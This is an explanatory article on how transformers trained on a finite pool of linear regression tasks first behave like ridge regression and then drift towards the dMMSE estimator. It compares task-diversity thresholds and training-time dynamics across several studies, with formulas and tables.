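# Transient ridge-like solutions in transformers trained on a finite set of linear regression tasks

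## The regression task and its two candidate solutions

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence as input and produces an output at every position. Large language models are transformers trained to predict the next piece of a text. They can often infer a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a new file for a software repository in the style of the files already in its input.

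Researchers found transient ridge-like solutions while studying in-context learning on a simple problem, linear regression. Early in training, a transformer that sees regression sequences from a limited set of tasks can predict much as ridge regression does. Ridge regression is a textbook method that works on any linear task, including tasks absent from the training data. With further training, the model drifts towards a rule that does better on the training tasks and worse on nearly all other tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues named this "transient ridge" in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025).

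It is surprising that the model passes near ridge regression, because the training objective favours the specialised rule throughout training and a perfect optimiser would go straight to it. Linear regression is a good setting for studying this because researchers can write down the best possible predictor exactly, both for the training tasks and for all tasks, and compare a real network with each, which they can't do for English text.

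### How the training sequences are made

The standard setting comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). A task is a vector t of D coefficients. Before training, the experimenter draws M task vectors t₁, …, t_M independently from the standard Gaussian N(0, I_D) and keeps them fixed throughout the run. M is the task diversity.

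Every training sequence then starts with a uniform random choice of one of the M tasks. The experimenter draws K inputs x₁, …, x_K from N(0, I_D) and computes a label for each,

$$y_k = t \cdot x_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

where σ² is the noise variance. The transformer receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on up to the K-th pair. The vector t never appears in the sequence, so the model has to work out from the pairs which linear rule produced them.

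Training uses only M tasks, but each step draws fresh sequences, so the model never sees the same sequence twice (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*). Carroll and colleagues trained each model on 153.6 million sequences, which works out to 1.2 million per task at M = 128. In this field, "memorizing" means that the model has absorbed the M task vectors in some form, not that it has stored individual sequences.

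To give the pairs to a transformer, Carroll and colleagues encode each x and each y as a separate token, a vector of D + 1 numbers. The token for y has the label in its first slot and zeros in the rest, while the token for x has a zero in its first slot followed by the D coordinates of x. A sequence of K pairs becomes 2K tokens, and the prediction of y_k is the first number of the output at the token for x_k. A causal mask blocks each position from reading later ones, so this prediction can't depend on y_k itself.

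The training loss is the squared error averaged over all K positions:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f(S_k) - y_k\bigr)^2, \qquad S_k = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k).$$

Here f is the function that the network computes and S_k is the context available for the k-th prediction. One pass over a sequence therefore involves K regression problems that share a task, the first with no examples and the last with K − 1. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring every position important for their results. Many regression methods give the same answer when they have enough context, so the early predictions show which method a network approximates.

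Raventós and colleagues mostly used D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.25. Carroll and colleagues used the same D and K but halved σ² to 0.125. Other papers vary the setup. Turnbull and Simon write T, d, L and ε² for M, D, K and σ², give the inputs variance 1/D in each coordinate, and score a single prediction that follows K complete examples. All of these papers draw a finite pool of tasks once from a Gaussian.

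### The best prediction is a posterior mean

Suppose the context S_k is given and a predictor must return one number f for the label y_k. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(f - y_k)^2 \mid S_k\bigr] = \bigl(f - E[y_k \mid S_k]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y_k \mid S_k).$$

The predictor f affects only the first part, which is zero when f equals the conditional mean of the label and positive otherwise. Because the noise in y_k has mean zero and is independent of the context, this conditional mean is E[t | S_k] · x_k. The best possible predictor therefore estimates the task by its posterior mean, the average over all tasks weighted by their probability given the examples, and applies the estimate to the new input. Even this prediction has some error. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that, for inputs with unit variance, its squared error against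 the noiseless label is the trace of the posterior covariance, or the total uncertainty left about the D coefficients.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior mean from a prior p(t), which describes how often each task occurs before any examples arrive, and from the likelihood of the labels:

$$\hat t_k = \frac{\int t\; p(t)\,\prod_{j<k} p(y_j \mid x_j, t)\, dt}{\int p(t)\,\prod_{j<k} p(y_j \mid x_j, t)\, dt}, \qquad p(y_j \mid x_j, t) \propto \exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{(y_j - t\cdot x_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

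The likelihood depends only on how a task generates labels, which is the same for every task distribution. The two candidate solutions therefore differ only in p(t).

### Ridge: the Gaussian prior

Take first the distribution from which the experimenter drew the tasks, p(t) = N(0, I_D). Multiplying this density by the likelihood of k − 1 examples gives a posterior proportional to

$$\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\bigl[\,\|Y - Xt\|^2 + \sigma^2\|t\|^2\,\bigr]\Bigr),$$

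where X is the matrix whose rows are x₁, …, x_{k−1} and Y is the column of their labels. The exponent is quadratic in t, so the posterior is itself Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. The peak is the t that minimises the expression in square brackets. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + σ²I_D) t = XᵀY, and so

$$\hat t_k^{\,\text{ridge}} = \bigl(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_D\bigr)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

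This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of σ² times the squared length of the coefficient vector. In general, the penalty's weight is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, and here it equals the noise variance σ² because the prior variance is one. With noisier labels, the estimate is pulled more strongly towards zero. With no examples, it is the zero vector.

Other papers write the same penalty differently. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the result standard in *Transformers as Statisticians* and give the penalty as Dσ²/K. The penalty takes that form if the task coefficients have variance 1/D and the squared errors are averaged over the K examples. The appendix of Raventós and colleagues omits an overall factor of one half in the exponents, which changes the width of the posterior but not its mean.

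The formula does not depend on the M training tasks, so a network that computed it would do equally well whether or not the task in its context had occurred in training.

### dMMSE: the uniform prior over the training tasks

During training, however, t does not come from a Gaussian. It comes from a list of M vectors, each with probability 1/M. With that prior the integrals become sums and the factor 1/M cancels:

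$$\hat t_k^{\,\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, t_m, \qquad w_m = \frac{\exp\!\bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - t_l\cdot x_j)^2\bigr)}.$$

Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It predicts the labels in the context with each training task, sums the squared errors, and gives the task a weight that falls exponentially as that sum grows. The estimate is the weighted average of the training tasks. With no examples, all the weights are equal and the estimate is the plain mean of the M task vectors. When one training task fits the context much better than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight. This happens with fewer examples when σ² is small, because noise is then less likely to explain a given error.

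Because the weights are positive and add up to one, dMMSE can only return weighted averages of the training tasks (points in their convex hull), while ridge can return any vector.

Both formulas are defined independently of transformers. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) compares multilayer perceptrons, which are feed-forward networks without attention, to the same two estimators, and *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) does so for a simplified linear transformer. The best predictor depends on the data, but which one a network can reach, and when, depends on the network and its training.

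### Where the two agree and where they part

On the training distribution dMMSE is optimal for every finite M. This follows directly from the derivation: the uniform prior over the M tasks is the true prior for training sequences, and the posterior mean under the true prior minimises the squared error at each position separately. The split of the squared error also gives the price of using ridge instead. Averaged over training sequences,

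$$\text{loss(ridge)} - \text{loss(dMMSE)} = E\bigl[(\text{ridge prediction} - \text{dMMSE prediction})^2\bigr],$$

with the squared difference averaged over positions as well. The right-hand side is positive whenever the two predictors disagree, so some gain from specialising remains however many tasks there are, as long as their number is finite. On sequences from the Gaussian the roles swap. Ridge is then optimal, and dMMSE pays the mean squared difference measured on those sequences.

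The gain of dMMSE over ridge shrinks as M grows. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the dMMSE estimate by M turns each into an average over M independent draws from N(0, I_D). By the law of large numbers, these averages approach the integrals in the Gaussian posterior mean, which is the ridge estimate. Carroll and colleagues state that, for a fixed context, dMMSE converges almost surely to ridge. Ridge is therefore nearly optimal on the training distribution when M is large.

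For a fixed context, convergence can be very slow if the context is long. With D = 8, σ² = 0.125 and fifteen examples, the Gaussian posterior fills about one part in tens of millions of the prior's volume, by a rough estimate. A pool of 30,000 tasks will seldom contain a vector that close to a new task, so dMMSE has to rely on a more distant one. The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. Raventós and colleagues compared the two predictors on new tasks with M = 2²⁰, about a million, and found that dMMSE moved steadily further from ridge as they raised D from 8 to 32.

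When the sequence comes from a training task, both estimates approach the true task as examples accumulate, because the evidence eventually outweighs either prior. They differ mostly at early positions, especially where there are fewer examples than coefficients. The examples then leave some directions of t undetermined. Ridge sets the coefficients along those directions to zero, the centre of its prior, while dMMSE estimates them from the training tasks that fit the examples.

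The first position is a slight exception. Ridge predicts zero there and dMMSE predicts with the mean of the M tasks, so the expected squared difference between them is D/M, or about 0.06 for D = 8 and M = 128 (my calculation). The gap grows after a few examples. For D = 8 and σ² = 0.125, one example carries at most about three bits of information on average, and telling 128 tasks apart takes seven, so two or three examples may be enough for dMMSE to find the right task (my rough estimate). Ridge has eight coefficients to estimate and needs about eight examples to constrain them all. This fits Carroll and colleagues' finding that, on sequences from one training task, the loss varied most with M in the first five positions.

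### A worked example

An example with one coefficient shows how the two solutions behave on a task outside the training set. Let D = 1 and σ² = 0.25, let the training tasks be 1.0 and −0.5, and let the new task be 0.6. Every observation is at x = 1 and happens to have no noise, so every label in the context is 0.6. All the figures are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on a trained model.

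After n such examples the ridge estimate is 0.6n / (n + 0.25). One example gives 0.6/1.25 = 0.48.

For dMMSE, the task 1.0 misses the label by 0.4 and the task −0.5 misses it by 1.1, so the squared errors are 0.16 and 1.21. Dividing these by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 0.32 and 2.42, and exponentiating their negatives gives 0.726 and 0.089. Scaling these to sum to one gives weights of 0.89 and 0.11, so the estimate is 0.89 × 1.0 + 0.11 × (−0.5), about 0.84.

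The table continues the calculation alongside the same one for a sequence from the training task 1.0, where every label is 1.0.

| Examples seen | Ridge, new task 0.6 | dMMSE, new task 0.6 | Ridge, training task 1.0 | dMMSE, training task 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

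On the new task, more context brings ridge closer to the correct value, 0.6, and dMMSE closer to 1.0. By the fourth example, the odds favor the training task at 1.0 over the one at −0.5 by more than 4,000 to 1, and the dMMSE estimate is nearly 1.0. Further examples cannot correct it, because its prior assigns 0.6 zero probability. dMMSE likewise ends up at 1.0 for any new task above 0.25, the midpoint between the two training tasks, and at −0.5 for any new task below it.

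On the training task, by contrast, dMMSE is more accurate. After one example it is off by 0.02 and ridge by 0.20. Ridge catches up as the number of examples grows, but the training loss weights early and late positions equally, so a model that specialises gets a lower loss from dMMSE's early advantage.

### Two losses

Carroll and colleagues tracked a model through training with two test losses, both the mean squared error over all K positions. The in-distribution loss uses new sequences built from the M training tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. The out-of-distribution loss uses sequences whose tasks are newly drawn from N(0, I_D). The team computed each loss on a fixed set of 512 sequences not in the training data.

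Given this split of the squared error, the in-distribution loss is the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and those of dMMSE on training tasks, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. The out-of-distribution loss is likewise the mean squared distance from ridge's predictions on Gaussian tasks, plus a constant. Finite test sets add some sampling error. If the out-of-distribution loss rises while the in-distribution loss falls, the model is becoming more like dMMSE on the M training tasks and less like ridge on Gaussian tasks.

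This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on new examples of the same kind. Here the model keeps improving on new sequences from the training tasks. A validation set drawn from the training distribution would show steady progress, so detecting the loss of generality requires testing on new tasks. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) reports this pattern at certain task diversities and calls it forgetting.

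dMMSE can have a high loss on new tasks. With M = 1, it applies the single training task to every sequence, regardless of the examples. Its expected out-of-distribution loss is then about 2D + σ², compared with D + σ² for a model that always predicts zero (calculated).

Any departure from ridge raises the out-of-distribution loss, even if the model is simply getting worse, so a rise alone does not show that the model is turning into dMMSE. A falling in-distribution loss is better evidence, and directly comparing the model's predictions with those of ridge and dMMSE is better still. Such comparisons are the basis for the claim that transformers trained this way end up close to one predictor or the other, depending largely on M.

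## Which solution a trained transformer ends with

### The original sweep

The experiment behind that claim dates from June 2023. Earlier work had given transformers a new regression task in every training sequence and found that they learned ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues introduced the fixed pool of M tasks to find out what a transformer learns from a limited number of tasks.

Their base model follows the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It has 8 layers, 2 attention heads per layer and a vector of 128 numbers for each token. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, with D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.25. The team repeated the run with M up to 2²⁰, always using 128 million sequences in total, so a larger M meant fewer sequences per task. Each task had 2 million sequences at M = 2⁶, about 3,900 at 2¹⁵ and 122 at 2²⁰ (calculated).

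They compared each trained model's loss with the losses of ridge and dMMSE, both on training tasks and on new Gaussian tasks. They also measured how far its predictions lay from those of each predictor:

$$\Delta = E\Bigl[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f(S_k) - g(S_k)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where g is either ridge or dMMSE. With two predictors and two kinds of task, this gives four distances per model. Two of them, the distance to dMMSE on training tasks and the distance to ridge on Gaussian tasks, carry the same information as the two test losses. The distance to ridge on training tasks adds something new, because it separates a model that behaves like ridge there from one that has merely learned the training tasks badly.

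With up to about M = 64 training tasks, the model's loss on those tasks closely matched dMMSE's, and it did much worse than ridge on new tasks. With more than 64, it moved away from dMMSE and towards ridge on both training and new tasks. dMMSE also converges to ridge as M grows, but the transformer did so at much smaller M and therefore performed much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

At a fixed length of training, this change is gradual, with no obvious point where the model starts to count as ridge. Raventós and colleagues found a dividing point by training again with batches of 512 and 1,024. The extra sequences moved the model away from ridge when there were 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, and closer to it when there were 2¹⁵ or more. This puts the model's task diversity threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks.

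The team also tested the model on blends of two training vectors, mixed in varying proportions and rescaled to the average length of the pair. With 2⁵ training tasks, the model's error matched dMMSE's at every proportion and was worse than ridge's at the halfway point. With 2¹⁰ tasks, the model beat dMMSE at the halfway point but not ridge, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge. The halfway blends are far from the training tasks, so a model that only retrieved stored tasks would do badly on them.

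### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Even with 2¹⁵ tasks, dMMSE has an advantage on the training data, because by a rough calculation it can identify the right task after about eight examples. The trained transformer's in-distribution loss stays above that of dMMSE, which is the best predictor for the training data.

Raventós and colleagues call this "non-Bayesian" in-context learning, taking dMMSE as the Bayesian predictor. Since dMMSE fails on new tasks, they argue that the ability to solve them depends on not reaching the training optimum.

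The label "non-Bayesian" is easy to misread, because ridge is also a Bayesian predictor, with a Gaussian prior. An earlier workshop version, *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression*, describes the high-M model as a Bayesian estimator whose prior is the distribution that generated the tasks. The two descriptions are compatible because the model is non-Bayesian only relative to a prior over the M tasks it trained on.

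Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer could still be computing dMMSE, but with a blurred memory of the tasks. They compared it with a smoothed dMMSE, whose prior replaces each training task with a small Gaussian centred on it, and chose the width that gave the lowest loss on new tasks. From 2¹³ training tasks onward, the transformer still did better on new tasks than the smoothed dMMSE. This rules out blur of the same width around every task, but not every form of imprecise memory.

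Raventós and colleagues also drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian and for which ridge is not optimal. The threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. They conclude that above the threshold transformers learn the best predictor for whatever distribution produced the tasks, so ridge appears because the tasks came from a Gaussian. The Laplace evidence is somewhat weaker because the benchmark was another transformer, trained on unlimited Laplace tasks, rather than an exact formula.

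Carroll and colleagues prefer the label "non-Bayesian pre-training". With enough data, Bayesian inference over the network's weights would settle on the solution with the lowest loss, which a transformer that stays near ridge does not do. Under this label, the puzzle is how training selects the weights rather than how the network handles a context. The label rests on the assumption that gradient-based training should resemble Bayesian inference, which they consider unsettled.

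### A second study with a much lower threshold

In January 2025, Carroll and colleagues reported the end states of 2-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, trained at σ² = 0.125. They used pools of M = 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks, and trained one more model on a fresh Gaussian task for every sequence. Each pool contained all the smaller ones, so every pool included the first task, t₁, and they could compare all the models on the same sequences.

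Models with up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, and models with 362 or more ended close to ridge. The two models with 182 and 256 tasks ended between these solutions. Their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped, so longer training might have changed where they ended.

| | Raventós and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads, width | 8, 2, 128 | 2, 4, 512 |
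| Noise variance σ² | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Batch size and steps | 256 × 500,000 | 1,024 × 150,000 |
| Training sequences | 128 million | 153.6 million |
| Learning rate | rises, then falls | rises, then stays constant |
| Close to dMMSE | M up to about 64 | M up to 128 |
| In between | about 64 to 16,384 | 182 and 256 |
| Close to ridge | 32,768 and above | 362 and above |

The change to ridge comes at about 90 times as many tasks in the first study as in the second (calculated). The amount of data probably doesn't explain this, since the totals are similar. Almost everything else differs, and Carroll and colleagues caution that some of their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Halving the noise makes each example more informative, which changes both predictors and the gap between them. The learning rate schedules differ in shape, and the rates also differ in size, with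 a peak of 0.003 in the second study and usually 0.001 in the first.

The models are hard to compare by size. Carroll and colleagues describe theirs as smaller and wider, but the 8-layer model of Raventós and colleagues has only about 1.6 million parameters (calculated assuming GPT-2's usual feed-forward layers), fewer than the models of Carroll and colleagues. Raventós and colleagues also got a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², from a 4-layer model with 64 numbers per token, so capacity has some effect.

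The two studies also define the threshold differently. Raventós and colleagues define it by what happens when they add training data, while Carroll and colleagues use the solution a model has reached at the end of one run. The numbers 362 and 2¹⁵ therefore depend on the training setup, and neither is a constant of eight-dimensional regression.

The order of the end states is more robust. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares transformers trained for 100,000 steps with a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, on linear regression under several conditions and on other problems, including drawing balls from urns. In every setting, as the number of tasks grew, the transformers' behaviour on sequences from the training distribution shifted from resembling the memorizing predictor to resembling the generalizing one.

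### Diversity as spread

The number of training tasks doesn't measure how much they differ from one another. A model might learn less about regression in general from a thousand nearly identical task vectors than from a hundred that point in all directions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore varied the region from which the training tasks are drawn. In *Specialization-Generalization Transition in Exemplar-Based In-Context Learning*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, they reported a transition from models that work only within that region to models that work on the entire task space. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full.

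Their tasks are vectors of length one, so they lie on a sphere. Training tasks come from a cap of the sphere, which contains all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At φ = 15° the tasks are all similar, and at φ = 180° the cap is the whole sphere. In the main experiment every sequence has a fresh task from the cap, so the number of tasks is unlimited and only their spread changes. The team trained 12 transformers, one for each multiple of 15° up to 180°, with D = 10, K = 50 and no noise, and tested each one on bands of tasks at increasing angles from the centre of the cap.

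Below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upward, the error was low and nearly equal in every band, even for tasks pointing almost directly away from the centre. With σ² = 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface at D = 10 (calculated), so these models miss only a small region in training. That share alone does not seem to decide the outcome, though, because at D = 3 the same cap covers only 75% of the sphere and the transition still came near 120°. The transition also stayed near 120° in models with 2, 3 and 10 layers. By contrast, Raventós and colleagues found that the count threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ at D = 8 to 2¹⁶ at D = 32.

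These models also depart from the Bayesian predictor for their training distribution. On a task outside the cap, a predictor whose prior covers only the cap can at best pick the nearest vector in the cap. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more beat that on tasks near the opposite pole. This may be partly because ignoring the cap adds little error in this setup. Without noise, ordinary least squares recovers the task exactly from ten examples, so knowledge of the cap helps only at the start of a 50-example sequence. The models trained on narrow caps did use the cap, and they beat least squares when the context was short.

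Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models to see how the spread and number of tasks interact, using caps of every size and pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks from their own cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks only inside that cap. Models needed both a wide cap and a large pool to solve tasks everywhere, and they needed fewer tasks when the cap was wider.

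Other researchers also use the number of tasks, M, but divide it by the dimension, D. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, a simplified transformer goes from memorizing to generalizing at M/D = 1 when contexts are very long, which would be 8 tasks at D = 8. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the pool from 24 to 192 tasks at D = 24 and finds that larger pools narrow the gap between training tasks and unseen ones. For a kernel learner, whose internal features stay fixed during training, the gap narrowed partly because accuracy on the training tasks got worse. For a learner that adapts its features, it narrowed mainly because accuracy on unseen tasks improved.

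Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out that "task diversity" has also meant the number of function classes in the training data, such as linear and quadratic regression. They draw their training tasks from several Gaussians, each confined to a low-dimensional subspace, and propose calling the tasks diverse if there are at least two subspaces and they share some directions.

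They prove that the error of a single layer of linear attention, trained to its optimum and given very long contexts, reaches the noise floor σ² on any task within the span of the training subspaces, including regions where training tasks never occur. If the test subspace is tilted by an angle θ out of that span, the error becomes q sin²θ + σ², where q is the dimension of the span. Experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer showed the same pattern. The shared directions make training faster, but the generalisation result holds without them, so in this model the span determines which tasks the final network can solve.

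A full transformer can specialise to its training tasks even when they span the whole task space. This happens with tasks from a 15° cap, which spans all ten dimensions of its space, and with 64 Gaussian tasks, which almost surely span all eight dimensions of theirs. The theorems describe a layer that averages the products of labels and inputs, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies it to the new input. Such a layer can learn which directions the tasks occupy, but it cannot weight separate tasks by how well each one fits the context. Deeper transformers with standard attention can approximate that weighting, and both the number of tasks and their spread affect which solution they end with.

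## How the ridge-like solution appears and fades during training

Raventós and colleagues evaluated their transformers mainly at the end of training. A model that ends close to dMMSE may have been close to ridge earlier in training, which a test of the final weights cannot detect. Researchers found this temporary ridge-like phase by measuring the out-of-distribution loss at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

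### The first report

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* first reported the detour in linear regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal used the same setting as Raventós and colleagues, with the same 8-layer network, batch size and 500,000 training steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, rose for the first half of the run and fell for the second. They trained twenty models, one for each power of two from M = 2 to M = 2²⁰.

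With 2 to 8 tasks, the out-of-distribution loss never fell below its starting value, and the model ended up matching dMMSE. With 16 to 64 tasks, this loss fell and then rose again. It stayed above the in-distribution loss throughout and matched dMMSE's out-of-distribution loss at the end.

With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the out-of-distribution loss fell further. At its lowest point it equalled the in-distribution loss and matched the loss of ridge. It then rose, and by the end of training it lay between the losses of ridge and dMMSE. With 4,096 or more tasks, the two test losses stayed equal and continued to match ridge, and the ridge-like solution did not fade.

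The paper is inconsistent about whether models trained on 16 to 64 tasks show forgetting. The main text lists them under "no forgetting", while the appendix describes their loss falling and rising and counts them as cases of forgetting. The appendix fits the paper's other results better, because forgetting also appeared at every M from 16 to 2,048 in a comparison of model sizes.

A single average loss could match ridge's by accident if errors on short contexts offset those on long ones, so the team compared the losses at each context length. For M = 256, the transformer agreed with ridge at every length when its out-of-distribution loss was lowest, and later checkpoints drifted to between ridge and dMMSE. The team also worked out which task vector the model's predictions implied. They gave it one context with many different final inputs, solved for the linear rule that produced its answers,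 and measured how far this vector was from the ridge and dMMSE estimates.

The upper limit of 2,048 tasks applies to training for 500,000 steps. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, extra data moved models trained on up to 2¹⁴ tasks away from ridge, so a model trained on 4,096 tasks that shows no fading by then may not have begun to specialise yet.

The team varied the setup to see whether the effect depended on its details:

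- **Model size.** Networks of every size they tried showed forgetting. From 256 tasks upward, larger networks had a higher out-of-distribution loss during training than smaller ones. With fewer tasks, size made no clear difference.
- **Learning rate.** At M = 128, the team tried several learning rates, with and without a schedule that changed the rate during the run. The amount of forgetting changed, but it occurred every time.
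- **Dimension.** Also at M = 128, they trained models with D = 3, 8 and 16, scaling σ² with D to keep the ratio of signal to noise constant. Models forgot more at higher D.

The effect of dimension is expected because dMMSE lies further from ridge at higher D, so a model that specialises loses more performance on new tasks.

Forgetting also occurred when the functions were not linear. In one experiment, each function was a weighted sum of ten products of input coordinates, and the training pool limited which sets of ten products could appear.

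The order of events is the reverse of that in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training examples and much later finds a rule that works on unseen ones. In-context learning fades similarly in classification tasks. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers first learned to answer from the examples in the context and later switched to answers stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling.

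### A set of runs designed for comparison

Carroll and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with many more checkpoints. They started all 24 transformers from the same random weights, so any differences between the models came from the training data.

The nested pools also made the models easier to compare, because all the pools share one task, t₁, which the team call the root task. The team compared the models' predictions on this task. With separate pools, differences in the test sequences would have blurred the comparison.

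The team trained the transformers for 150,000 steps with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate rose linearly to its peak over the first 50,000 steps. The team used no weight decay, so the ridge-like solution can fade without an explicit penalty on large weights.

Each training run produced 2,203 checkpoints. About 1,500 were spaced 100 steps apart. The rest were spaced logarithmically, so most of those fall early in training, when the models change fastest.

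The team used these checkpoints to compute a critical time for each model, the training step at which its out-of-distribution loss is lowest. Because the raw loss curves are noisy, they first smoothed each one with a Gaussian kernel, which takes a weighted average over neighbouring checkpoints.

### From a direct path to a detour

Models trained on up to 4 tasks approached dMMSE directly. For M = 1, the out-of-distribution loss was lowest at step 0, before training. This makes sense because a model that applies one fixed task to every sequence does worse on new tasks than one that always predicts zero. The critical time was 20 steps for M = 2 and 40 steps for M = 4.

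In models trained on 6 or 8 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell part of the way towards ridge's before rising. With 16 to 128 tasks, it fell towards ridge's and then rose all the way to dMMSE's. With 182 and 256 tasks, it rose only part of the way back before training stopped. Models trained on 362 or more tasks approached the ridge solution and stayed close to it.

The detour also showed up in the models' predictions on the root task, whose path bent further towards ridge as M increased.

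Both studies found the same sequence of behaviours as M grows, but at different values of M:

| Loss on new tasks during training | Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no improvement | M = 1 to 4 | M = 2 to 8 |
| Falls part of the way to ridge, then rises | 6 and 8 | 16 to 64 |
| Falls close to ridge, then rises to dMMSE | 16 to 128 | none reported |
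| Falls close to ridge, then rises part of the way | 182 and 256 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Falls close to ridge and stays | 362 and above | 4,096 and above |

The boundaries between rows are approximate because each team classified its loss curves by eye or by broad description. Depth alone may not explain the shift, because the noise and learning rate schedule also differed.

### When the turn comes

The critical time increased with M across the range where models made a detour. The table gives it for pools of 16 to 256 tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the batch size and the learning rate schedule.

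| M | Critical time (steps) | Sequences seen per task by then | Learning rate then, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 164,000 | 5% |
| 24 | 3,030 | 129,000 | 6% |
| 32 | 3,180 | 102,000 | 6% |
| 46 | 3,300 | 73,000 | 7% |
| 64 | 9,200 | 147,000 | 18% |
| 90 | 12,540 | 143,000 | 25% |
| 128 | 14,700 | 118,000 | 29% |
| 182 | 24,900 | 140,000 | 50% |
| 256 | 29,700 | 119,000 | 59% |

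The number of sequences seen per task by the critical time is the critical time multiplied by the batch size, 1,024, and divided by M. For M = 16, this is 2,570 × 1,024 / 16, or about 164,000. Across the table, this number stays between roughly 70,000 and 165,000 while M grows sixteenfold and the critical time almost twelvefold, so the critical time is roughly proportional to M.

One would expect this if a model needed a certain amount of data from each task before it could specialise. Only sequences from a training task carry information about that task's vector, and a batch of 1,024 sequences contains about 64 from each task at M = 16 but only about 4 at M = 256.

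The critical time is only roughly proportional to M, though. It barely changes from M = 16 to M = 46, then nearly triples by M = 64. Such a jump can happen when a loss curve has a long, flat bottom, because a small change in the curve's shape can then shift its minimum a long way.

Smoothing adds to the uncertainty. The kernel has a standard deviation of 20. If the unit is one checkpoint, that is about 500 steps near step 2,570 and about 1,500 steps near step 29,700 (calculated). The 120-step gap between the critical times for M = 32 and M = 46 is too small to mean much.

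The model trained with M = 16 reached its lowest loss on new tasks after less than 2% of its training, and the model with M = 128 after about 10% (calculated). The rest of training made both models worse on new tasks overall but improved their predictions on the training tasks.

Every model has a critical time, even if it never leaves the ridge-like solution, because every loss curve has a lowest point. For M = 362, 512 and 724, it came at 28,300, 34,400 and 39,900 steps, yet these models ended close to ridge. For models trained on 1,024 or more tasks, it came in the last 12,000 steps. A critical time in the middle of training therefore shows that a model went on to specialise only if the loss also rises clearly afterwards.

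The number of sequences seen per task also doesn't determine whether a model moves away from ridge. The model with 362 tasks had seen about 80,000 sequences per task at its critical time, within the range of the smaller pools, and about 424,000 by the end (calculated). It still stayed close to ridge, and the reasons are disputed.

### How far the timing can be trusted

For every M up to 724, the critical time falls before step 50,000, while the learning rate was still rising. With Adam, update size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so step 29,700 could change the weights more than ten times as much as step 2,570. The difference in steps therefore understates how much more the model with 256 tasks had trained.

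A crude correction is to sum the learning rates of all the steps before the critical time. When the rate rises linearly from zero, this sum grows with the square of the number of steps. From M = 16 to M = 256, the critical time grows by a factor of 11.6 and the sum by a factor of about 134 (calculated). By this measure, the delay before the turn grows much faster than M. Neither measure is clearly right, and a run with a constant learning rate would test the relation more directly.

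The warm-up probably did not cause the temporary ridge-like phase, since *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* found forgetting without any schedule in its learning rate experiments at M = 128. The warm-up could still have changed when the phase ended and how quickly the models moved away from ridge.

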